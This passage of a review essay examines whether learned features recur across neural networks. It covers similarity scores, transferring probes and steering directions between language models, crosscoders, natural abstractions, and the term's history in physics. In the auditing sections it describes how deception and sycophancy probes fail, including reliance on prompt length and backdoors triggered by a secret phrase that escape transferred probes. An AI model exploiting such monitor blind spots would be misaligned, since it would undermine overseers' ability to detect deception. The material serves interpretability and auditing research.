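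| First network | Second network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for features a and b | Neurons for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 1 |
| Features a and b with strengths 3 and 1 | The same features with strengths 1 and 3 | 0.22 |
| 100 equally strong features | 99 of the same features | 0.995 |

In the first case, the score is perfect even though no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, so the score can't show which directions are features. In the second case, the networks have exactly the same features but a low score, so a fall in CKA doesn't show that networks have learned different things. In the third case, one network lacks a feature entirely and the score hardly changes.

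Rare features are even easier to miss. A feature that is active on one input in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,024 inputs. The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extracted are closer to individual features than a single score is, but they extracted only 50 per model, and they note that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead them. On ImageNet, representations became more alike by four different measures as resistance increased, but the networks' predictions agreed less. The trend in representations was much less consistent for networks trained on two other image datasets, although earlier work had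 suggested that all such networks learn nearly the same representation.

By three of the scores, representations were even slightly more alike for images on which the networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into a choice of class. Retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike.

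## Which interpretability and auditing plans depend on universality

If models share features, researchers can apply what they learned about an old model to a new one. Plans for understanding and auditing AI systems differ in how much reuse they assume. The table ranks them from most to least dependent on universality.

| Plan | What must recur across models | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
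| Reusing one catalogue of features | Nearly all features | Features missing from the catalogue escape notice |
| Explaining large models by small ones | Circuits, across sizes | The explanation describes the wrong algorithm |
| Alignment through natural abstractions | The concepts in which people state their goals | Instructions have no faithful translation |
| Moving probes and steering directions | One property, after a fitted map | The tool fails on the new model, perhaps unnoticed |
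| Crosscoders | Enough features to line up two models | Almost everything looks exclusive to one model |
| Analysing each model afresh | No particular features | Each new model costs as much as the last |
| Behavioural tests | Nothing inside the model | No effect |

### A catalogue of features

Besides saving work, the "periodic table" of features might help researchers rule out unwanted behaviour. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that people would like to be able to say a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. Ordinary tests measure average behaviour on a sample of inputs, but this claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the sample. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to check each feature instead of each input. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and it also requires solving superposition and applying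 the methods to very large models.

Researchers would need strong universality to reuse the same list of features on every new model. Partial universality would still help them explore a new model, but it wouldn't let them claim that the model never does something, because an auditor who recognises 95% of its features doesn't know what the other 5% do. Circuits are harder to reuse. If each feature recurs with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all 20 features of a circuit recur only about 36% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, since related features may recur together, but the connections between them must match as well.

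### Small models as guides to large ones

Small models take less compute to study, and researchers often hope that the circuits they find in them also explain larger models. The base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, shows how such circuits can fail to explain a larger model.

The evidence is better for features than for circuits. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps, plus a constant shift, between the activations of smaller and larger models from the same family, and used them to transfer a small model's sparse autoencoder to a larger model. The transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but in a pair of Pythia models, using it as the starting point for further training took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

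Features that respond to sentence structure carried over fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings. If so, a small model is least informative about the features that are new in a large one, which are often those an auditor most wants to know about.

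### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some hopes for alignment rest on the broader hypothesis that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts as humans. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. Under the hypothesis, human concepts are mostly summaries of this information. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Wentworth's slides, gives the example of a gas. A full description lists every molecule's position and velocity, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature are enough for most purposes far from the gas.

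Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same biased coin, with Λ as the coin's bias. The bias explains why the batches have similar proportions of heads, and either batch is usually enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

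Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions using a different variable Λ′, which meets the first condition, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′. Since Λ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, it must be independent of itself given Λ′. This is possible only if Λ′ determines Λ. If both variables are natural latents, then by the same argument each determines the other, and the agents can translate between them.

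The theorem doesn't show that most human concepts are natural latents, or how a network would encode one. The agents still have to learn which words refer to which latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, criticises both its progress and its relevance to alignment.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would fail if, as Eliezer Yudkowsky expects, AI systems had concepts with no faithful translation into human ones. Developers couldn't give such a system human values or get it to do what they meant by an instruction. Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, would also fail unless it happened to be an exceptionally natural concept. Interpretability would provide only weak correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth gives a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

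These plans need the agreement about concepts to hold for future systems far more capable than any that researchers have compared. They don't need matching neurons or directions, because two models can encode the same concept differently.

### Whether convergence would make alignment tractable

Critics objected in April 2026 that convergence would not be enough, because it also matters what models converge on. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people chose to write. Their agreement may reflect the human-scale world as people record it rather than a structure that any intelligent system would discover. A system that learned mainly from simulations or its own experiments might develop other concepts. On this view, models share concepts because of their current training data, which developers could change.

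The critics also make two arguments from physics. The much stronger one is that theories for different scales often don't turn smoothly into one another, so a model trained on data from every scale might learn a patchwork of concepts instead of a single scheme. For the other, they point out that the renormalization group requires choosing a rule for averaging out detail. But all valid rules should give the same exponents, so the choice doesn't make universality in physics a matter of convention.

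A separate problem is that a system can have a concept without acting on it, as a fraudster can understand honesty. One commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably aim a system at any goal its builders intend, even one the system represents. The commenter expects AI systems to share concepts such as electrons, but not concepts that depend on how the thinker works, such as "easy to understand". Human values and corrigibility mostly belong to the second group. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are.

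The best reply is that a shared concept makes research easier even if it doesn't solve alignment. A system probably has to represent what people value to predict them well. Another commenter argues that researchers with good interpretability tools could then read out this representation and use it as a starting point, if they separately learned how to set a system's goals. Wentworth also has little hope that ordinary training can set goals. One alternative is to find the part of a system that searches for plans and give it a different target.

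This reply doesn't require concepts to be unique. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones and is optimistic that a system with many useful abstractions would have ours among them. That seems reasonable for systems trained on human data. But someone would still have to find the right abstraction and make the system act on it, and convergence helps mainly with finding it.

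### Moving probes and steering directions

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activation space, fitted to examples labelled for a property, such as whether a prompt is safe. Its inner product with an example's activation vector gives the example a score for that property. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

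Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each of the 30 ordered pairs, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the activations, and applied that rotation to the probe.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) described each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred fixed texts. The texts are the same for every model, so a probe that takes these angles as input can run on any model without a fitted map.

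| Property | Source | AUROC of the target's own probe | AUROC of a moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | Alpman and Altun | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Truth of statements | Alpman and Altun | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy, probe from average difference | Alpman and Altun | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy, probe from logistic regression | Alpman and Altun | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Unsafe answers | Bakker and Louizos | 0.95 | 0.86 |
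| Correctness of maths solutions, moved to GPT-OSS-20B | Bakker and Louizos | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Probes for properties of the input transferred well between models. Probes for sycophancy, a property of the model's behaviour, transferred less well. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to match the user's opinion. Probes can sometimes transfer between models of very different sizes. Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe for correct exam answers from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with 70 billion, where it scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the larger model's own probe. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one gave a score near chance.

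Steering transfers less reliably between models. In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions by fitting a separate map for each pair of models. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a Gemma 2 model answer in another language and moved them to a different Gemma 2 model. The directions worked well for some languages and badly for others, and they worked better for common languages. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), truthfulness directions moved into a Qwen model had 64% and 69% of the effect of the model's own direction, while those moved into a Gemma model had 44% and 53%. Probes mostly transferred well, but those based on the difference between class averages failed whenever Gemma was involved. Alpman and Altun recommend this type of probe and didn't see that failure when they tested it on newer Gemma models, so advice from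 one set of models may not hold for another.

The map is necessary. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a fitted rotation can transfer facts between models trained separately, each on a single language. Without the rotation, the same intervention sometimes had the opposite effect.

### An auditor's probe

Suppose an auditor has a probe w that detects sycophancy in model A and wants to use it on model B. On A, the probe raises an alarm when

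w · (h_A − μ_A) > c

where h_A is the activation, μ_A is the average activation over some neutral texts, and c is a threshold. If R is the rotation from A to B, the test on B is

(Rw) · (h_B − μ_B) > c

Several things have to match for this to work.

| What must match | How it can fail | Check on B |
|---|---|---|
| What the label means | A and B are sycophantic on different prompts | Label B's own answers |
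| The property's presence | B doesn't represent it at that layer | Train a new probe on B |
| The direction | The map distorts or loses it | Compare the moved probe with the new one |
| The cue that the probe uses | The probe detects prompt length or wording | Vary these while holding the property fixed |
| The range of scores | The threshold is too high or too low | Reset it on B's ordinary, harmless inputs |

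Alpman and Altun found that the models' sycophancy labels, which record whether each prompt made a model give in, had an agreement of only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one shared set of prompts, this disagreement explained 98% of the average-difference probe's drop in performance. The probe's direction had transferred almost intact, but the probe was still predicting model A's behaviour.

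A probe trained on model A can fail on model B even when B represents the property. The maths probe was near chance on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. A probe that works on B is enough for monitoring, but it doesn't establish that B has the same feature as A. Olah points out that a probe for dog heads can work in a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes.

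*Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that transferred between three small model families with an average AUROC of 0.93. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe may have used length as a cue. When the honest prompts were padded to the same length, the score for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding itself may have disrupted Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but an auditor couldn't rely on the probe for that transfer.

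Probes can have this problem within one model too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that the directions a deception probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception comes in several kinds and that probes matched to each kind can do much better than a universal one. An auditor should therefore test probes on the kinds of deception that matter for B.

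Thresholds need similar care. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on one kind of prompt, but the moved probe then gave 31% on safe prompts of another kind. B's own probe gave 27%, so most of this error came from the change of prompts.

All of these checks require labelled examples from B, which the auditor could also use to train a new probe. Alpman and Altun calculated how many labels a new probe would need to match a transferred one. It took at most four for unsafe prompts and 57 for a set of maths problems. They conclude that retraining is usually better if the original texts are available, and that transfer is mainly useful when those texts are private or deleted.

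Steering needs its own checks, because a readable direction may not control behaviour. Adding the deception direction in *Rift* never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Similarity between directions doesn't establish control either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that steering directions in a Qwen model were moderately similar but had no effect on it. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with three controls of equal length: a random direction, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or model. An effect counts as specific only if every control produces an effect less than half as large.

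### Why average similarity is weak assurance

Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps, such as ridge regression, predicted B's activations more accurately than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but gave lower AUROCs when used to transfer probes.

The reason is that a quarter of the directions contained 97% of the variance in those sentences, so a map can reach a low average error by mapping these accurately and shrinking the rest. But the remaining directions contained 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths probe, measured by squared length. Ridge regression distorted the probes by shrinking the weakest quarter of the directions about seven times as much as the strongest, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink some directions more than others.

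Rare properties are even easier to lose, because the 600 texts may contain no example of them. A rotation fitted to 600 texts also covers at most 599 dimensions, while the models had between 2,560 and 4,096. The map could drop a direction that none of the texts used with hardly any change in the average fit.

The AUROC is also an average over all false-alarm rates, so it can hide losses at a particular rate. For unsafe prompts, the moved probe's AUROC was 0.97, close to the 0.98 of B's own probe. But with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, the moved probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and B's own probe caught 86%, so the moved probe missed about a third more. Such losses are hard to measure when unsafe examples are rare. When Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes to newer models, only 1% to 5% of the answers in one test were unsafe, and the estimates were very uncertain.

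Some dangerous features may exist only in B. If someone has trained B to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, A has no corresponding feature, so the auditor has no probe to transfer from A. The two models could still represent ordinary text almost identically.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, can help to find features of this kind. Each feature i has a direction in both models, a_i in A and b_i in B. The ratio

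|a_i| / (|a_i| + |b_i|)

is near 1 if the feature belongs only to A, near 0 if it belongs only to B, and near ½ if they share it. Because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, truly exclusive ones almost never appear. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore introduces a version that reserves some features for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero.

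The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, they found a feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with each feature changed its own model's behaviour as expected. When the researchers mapped the features into the other model with a separately fitted linear map, the features didn't have the same effect there.

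Most of the supposedly exclusive features didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. When the researchers repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with new random seeds, they found the broad Communist Party feature every time, but missed the American one and some narrower Chinese ones in some runs. A feature found only in Qwen also doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in a way that has no linear counterpart. The researchers recommend using the method to find candidates and then testing each one on the model itself.

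Crosscoders work best when universality is partial, because they need enough in common between two models to align them and some differences to detect.

### Fresh analysis and behavioural tests

Researchers can avoid most assumptions about universality by training new dictionaries and probes on each model and testing their effects there. The methods still have to work on each model's design, and an auditor would want to train more than one dictionary per model because dictionaries vary with the random seed. The main drawback is the extra labour, which might limit thorough audits to a few important models.

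Behavioural tests need no assumptions about a model's internals, but they can easily miss rare failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about one in 1,000. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them, and the bound does not apply to other kinds of prompts.

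A moved probe can help search for these failures by picking out prompts for the auditor to test. The auditor then judges B's actual answers, so a false alarm wastes only some time. But if the probe finds nothing, that is weak evidence that B is safe, because the probe may not work on B.

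## How the word is used and whether it misleads

An auditor who reads that features are universal may trust a probe transferred from one model to another more than the measurements justify, particularly if the auditor first learned the word in physics. There is little direct evidence about how readers interpret the word, but its history is better documented and gives some idea of what writers meant by it.

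### How physicists came to use it

In Physics of Scale's *Interview with Leo P. Kadanoff, part III*, Kadanoff recalls picking up the word in a Moscow dollar bar with the physicists Alexander Migdal and Alexander Polyakov. They were discussing a property of one of their equations and used the English word "universality". Kadanoff then "imported that word into the United States" for many things that people were working on there. His *Theories of Matter* instead describes the word as a translation from Russian. A footnote adds that one could also credit the concept to many others, including Robert Griffiths and a group at King's College London.

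The idea is older than the word. Polyakov (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson in Moscow*, traces it to a 1964 paper by Patashinskii and Pokrovsky. They described the correlations in a system by a function G that satisfies

1/G = 1/G₀ − Σ[G]

Here G₀ is what the correlations would be without interactions, and Σ, which depends on G, collects the effects of the interactions. Patashinskii and Pokrovsky assumed that the 1/G₀ term is negligible near a critical point. A small change to the material that affects only G₀ then does not affect the critical behaviour. Some of their other assumptions were wrong and gave them the wrong exponents, and they published a corrected theory in 1966. Polyakov regards Wilson's idea of irrelevant changes as a generalisation of theirs.

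Early versions of the claim were also wrong about which systems belong together. Kadanoff co-wrote a 1967 review organised around universality classes, but it put magnets and fluids, whose agreement is now the standard example of universality, in separate classes. He recalled that universality was the lesser idea in 1967 and became the main tool for explaining power laws only after Wilson's work.

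In 1976, Kadanoff still called universality in statistical physics "the universality hypothesis", the same phrase that interpretability researchers now use. *Universality* (Holme, 2021) quotes the definition, which sorts critical problems into classes by dimension, symmetry and "perhaps other criteria", and allows that properties within a class might vary continuously with a few parameters. By 2010, Kadanoff was also describing a much looser usage, in which two systems belong to the same class if they show "an unexpected or deeply rooted identity of behavior". By that standard, the curve detectors that recur in four image classifiers might already count as an example of universality.

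### Convergent learning and universality

Interpretability researchers used the term "convergent learning" before "universality". Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Convergent Learning*, in the comparison of image classifiers described earlier. The four networks' accuracies all fell between 58.6% and 58.9%, and Li and colleagues asked whether the networks had reached this level with the same features. They defined convergent learning broadly, to cover both features that match individually and groups of features that span similar subspaces. When they paired each first-layer neuron with its best counterpart in another network, the correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3.

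*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (July 2019) is the first of the works discussed here to borrow clearly from physics. It proposes sorting networks into universality classes, and a footnote compares this to water and ferromagnets having the same critical exponents. The researchers hoped to calculate a class's shared properties from its simplest network, as physicists do with the Ising model.

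"Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks" reports on 2,880 networks trained on each of three tasks. In one task, networks had to remember three binary values, and a typical solution had eight stable states, one for each combination. The pattern of transitions between states was very similar across network designs, but the comparison excluded the less than 10% of networks with an unusual number of stable states. In another task, networks had to produce waves of a requested frequency, and the frequencies of their internal oscillations differed slightly but systematically between designs. Such differences are small enough to ignore for many purposes, but in physics a systematic difference between two members of a universality class would need an explanation, as the helium discrepancy does.

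Eight months later, Olah and colleagues used both names, writing "Universality (or 'convergent learning')" and citing Li and colleagues. They did not cite the recurrent-network study, and none of their 44 references is from statistical physics. Their comparisons come mostly from biology. Olah also used a biological comparison to explain the word in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Olah said that animals have similar anatomies because of evolution and that networks likewise form the same features and circuits, "so we call that 'universality.'"

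The word may still have come from physics indirectly. Olah had worked at Google Brain, where several of the recurrent-network researchers worked, and the essay thanks Brice Menard, an astrophysicist, for comments. But this evidence is thin, and Olah and his coauthors don't appear to have explained where they got the word. Its ordinary English meaning is enough to explain the choice. Critics who accuse interpretability researchers of borrowing prestige from physics would need better evidence than a shared word.

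Researchers have also used the word for stronger and weaker claims. Olah and colleagues had called their evidence anecdotal, but in the interview Olah said that a network is "literally learning the same weights". People speak more loosely in interviews, and this overstatement does not come from physics. Chughtai and colleagues narrowed the original claim, "across models and tasks", by defining universality as different models learning similar features and circuits "when trained on similar tasks".

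### Where the physical meaning enters

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the comparison with physics explicit. In a table that matches tools in the theory of deep learning with tools in physics, Simon and colleagues have a row for universal phenomena, which puts "common inductive biases and representations across models" next to critical phenomena and renormalization group flow. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

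They use "universal" for three kinds of similarity:

- Different designs perform about equally well. For example, two leading types of image classifier reach similar accuracy when researchers match their computation, data and training methods.
- Different data sets have similar statistics. Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages.
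- Different networks learn similar representations and weights.

In one of their examples of the first kind, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This is much closer agreement than equal accuracy, but it is still agreement between outputs. Two networks can have the same outputs and different features, as the "difference" and "counting" networks showed, so the matching pictures don't establish that the generators share their internal parts.

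A footnote describes renormalization and then offers convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions, as "another apt analogy". If details stop mattering, as they do under renormalization, networks trained on quite different data could still end up alike, whereas under convergent evolution they should differ because they faced different problems. Simon and colleagues themselves point to evidence that similar representations come from structure in the data, which favours the biological analogy for learned features.

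Another argument is that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any single system. This works for magnets because they have only a few relevant properties in common. Language models may share most of the statistics of human writing, which can't be described so briefly. The argument makes a simple theory more plausible, but doesn't show that one exists.

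Simon and colleagues say that nobody fully knows how far the convergence of representations extends, and that it depends heavily on the choice of similarity score. These caveats come several pages after the table, so someone who reads only the table could think the analogy is firmer than Simon and colleagues do.

Other writers qualify the word where they use it. Greenspan and colleagues say they don't expect universality and criticality to hold for networks in general. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write of "weak forms of universality" in data and models, although their theory has a fixed point and relevant perturbations in the technical sense.

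In neuroscience, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict "strong claims of universality", even though some representations are shared. Neuroscientists compare networks with brains partly to learn which ingredients make a network more brain-like. If all good systems converged on the same representations, such comparisons would reveal little, so researchers who accepted the strong claim too early might give up a useful method.

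*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that favours the approach of physics, treats features and circuits as the biology of language models and reserves "universality" for general laws, such as those that relate a model's size to its performance. It still counts the convergence of representations as evidence for the physical approach. A commenter objected that physics also studies abrupt changes, and that safety failures are often narrow. Whatever researchers call it, a theory that averages over millions of weights will miss the event that matters if a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards.

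### What a reader might wrongly infer

Someone trained in physics could draw at least four conclusions that are sound for critical exponents but not for features.

| Inference | Basis in physics | Position for learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is exact | Members of a class share exponents exactly in the limit of an infinite system | Most measured matches are partial, and there is no agreed limit |
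| Someone knows the mechanism | Systems flow to a common fixed point | Shared data explain some cases, but nobody has found a flow for features |
| A few variables decide the outcome | Usually dimension, symmetry and the range of interactions | The number is unknown and may be large |
| The result extends to untested systems | Physicists can assign a new material to a class and predict its exponents | Researchers have to check each new model |

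The first mistake is easy to correct, since the reported scores usually show that the match isn't exact. Simon and colleagues describe a belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that could supply the missing limit. They say many theorists suspect that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere on a grid, but that nobody has made this idea precise or proved it.

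The fourth mistake could do the most damage, because an auditor who expected features to carry over might install a probe on a new model without labelling any of that model's answers. The probe might then perform no better than chance, as the probe for correct maths solutions did on GPT-OSS-20B.

But training in physics might also keep a reader from being misled, because physicists know that universality covers only certain quantities and holds only within a class of systems. Someone who knows only the everyday meaning of the word might infer that every network has the same features, which is a stronger claim than physicists make about magnets.

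There seem to be no published studies of how readers understand the word, so the harm remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving two groups the same results, described as "universality" to one group and as "partly matching features" to the other, and asking both to predict how well a probe will work on an unfamiliar model. If both groups made the same predictions, the argument over terminology would matter much less.

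### The case for keeping the word

The word "universality" is also used outside physics, and even within physics its technical meaning is not the only one. Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, points out that the ideal gas law also shows a form of universality, because very different gases obey it. In Morita's account, the law's simplicity comes from strong idealisations that physicists build into the model at the start, whereas for critical phenomena they begin with a complicated description and recover simplicity through the renormalization group.

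That distinction is also useful for networks. When researchers train one dictionary on several models, they partly assume in advance that the models share features. If they instead analyse two models separately and then find that the features match, the similarity comes from the models, although the tools may still have influenced it. Both results could reasonably be called universality, but the second is better evidence of it.

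The word also hasn't prevented researchers from testing the claim. The glossary by Olah and colleagues defines a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks". Chughtai and colleagues stated their own definition, tested it on small networks and reported "mixed evidence". Olah and colleagues argued that stating a strong version of a belief is valuable even if it may turn out to be false. That seems right here, because a bold, simple claim gave other researchers something to refute, and several have refuted parts of it.

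### The case against

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives "deconvolution" as an example of a precise term that became ambiguous through loose use. The word originally meant reversing a convolution, a mathematical operation that blends neighbouring values. Deep learning researchers began to use it for a different operation, and readers of later papers had to work out which one the writer meant. "Universality" carries a similar risk, because some papers on neural networks use it for fixed points and exponents while others use it for matching features. Readers meet both meanings regardless of where interpretability researchers got the word.

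Lipton and Steinhardt also warn about what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. One of their examples is "generalization". Technically, it means doing well on new examples of the same kind as the training data, but people also use it for success in new settings. Lipton and Steinhardt say that confusing the two leads people to overestimate current systems. Similarly, evidence that two seeds of one model share features could be mistaken for evidence that a future model with a new design will share them. Competing definitions of weak and strong universality add to the confusion.

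"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" objects to using suitcase words, which carry several meanings at once, in technical arguments, though it accepts that they can be useful as names for a broad aspiration. The paper supports its argument with examples but does not test whether readers are misled. It also suggests that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions. A physicist can make predictions about a material from its universality class. The statement that "features are universal" does not allow similar predictions until someone specifies which features, which models and how close a match to expect.

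The word may have misled people even within physics. Holme describes how the physicist Per Bak turned the hypothesis about critical exponents into a general "universality principle" in the book *How Nature Works*. Bak used it to justify simple models of almost anything, including things unrelated to critical points, such as milk production. Holme found no new evidence that would explain why the hypothesis became a principle, and wonders whether the name itself had helped. When researchers in Oslo tested Bak's best-known model, which describes avalanches in a sandpile, real sand didn't behave as predicted, and only one type of uncooked rice did.

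Holme's most serious complaint is that Bak's followers used the idea that details don't matter to excuse models that failed to fit reality. A claim defended like this can't be tested. Researchers could make the same mistake with features if they dismissed every mismatch as irrelevant. Allowing for a rotation is reasonable because it has an independent justification and leaves predictions that can fail. But a series of allowances, each made after seeing the data, would leave very little to test.

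*Complex Systems Science* (2012) reaches a related conclusion from a study of the field of complex systems, which applies such ideas to biology and society. Computational techniques and the idea of self-organization held the field together, not a universal theory. The study calls universality "another name for simplicity". Looking for simplicity worked for phase transitions, where the Ising model was enough, but the study finds the arguments for looking for it in biological or social systems unconvincing. These examples also weaken the suggestion that training in physics protects people from being misled by the word, since many of those who used it too broadly were physicists.

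### Other names

Each of the obvious replacements has problems of its own.

| Term | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Short, familiar and broad enough for every version of the claim | May suggest that there are no exceptions, or that the theory from physics applies |
| Convergent learning | Refers to learning, and recalls convergent evolution | May suggest that networks keep getting more alike, and "convergence" already means that training has settled down |
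| Consistency across seeds | Names exactly what varies | Too narrow for different designs or data, and unclear about whether the seed belongs to the model or the autoencoder |
| Shared features | Plain, and compatible with exceptions | Leaves out circuits, algorithms and whole representations |

"Convergent learning" has better associations, because convergence in biology doesn't require exact copies. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, but their retinas are wired in opposite directions. Something similar seems to be true of the circuits in the two models of computer code. The term also fits the evidence that shared data produce shared features. But changing terms now would make six years of papers harder to find, and readers could still mistake a partial match for a complete one.

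It is probably best to keep "universality" as the name of the hypothesis and avoid it when reporting results. For example, a paper could name the models, report how strongly their features correlated and whether the models were trained on the same text, and give the score for two autoencoders trained on a single model, rather than say that features are universal across architectures.
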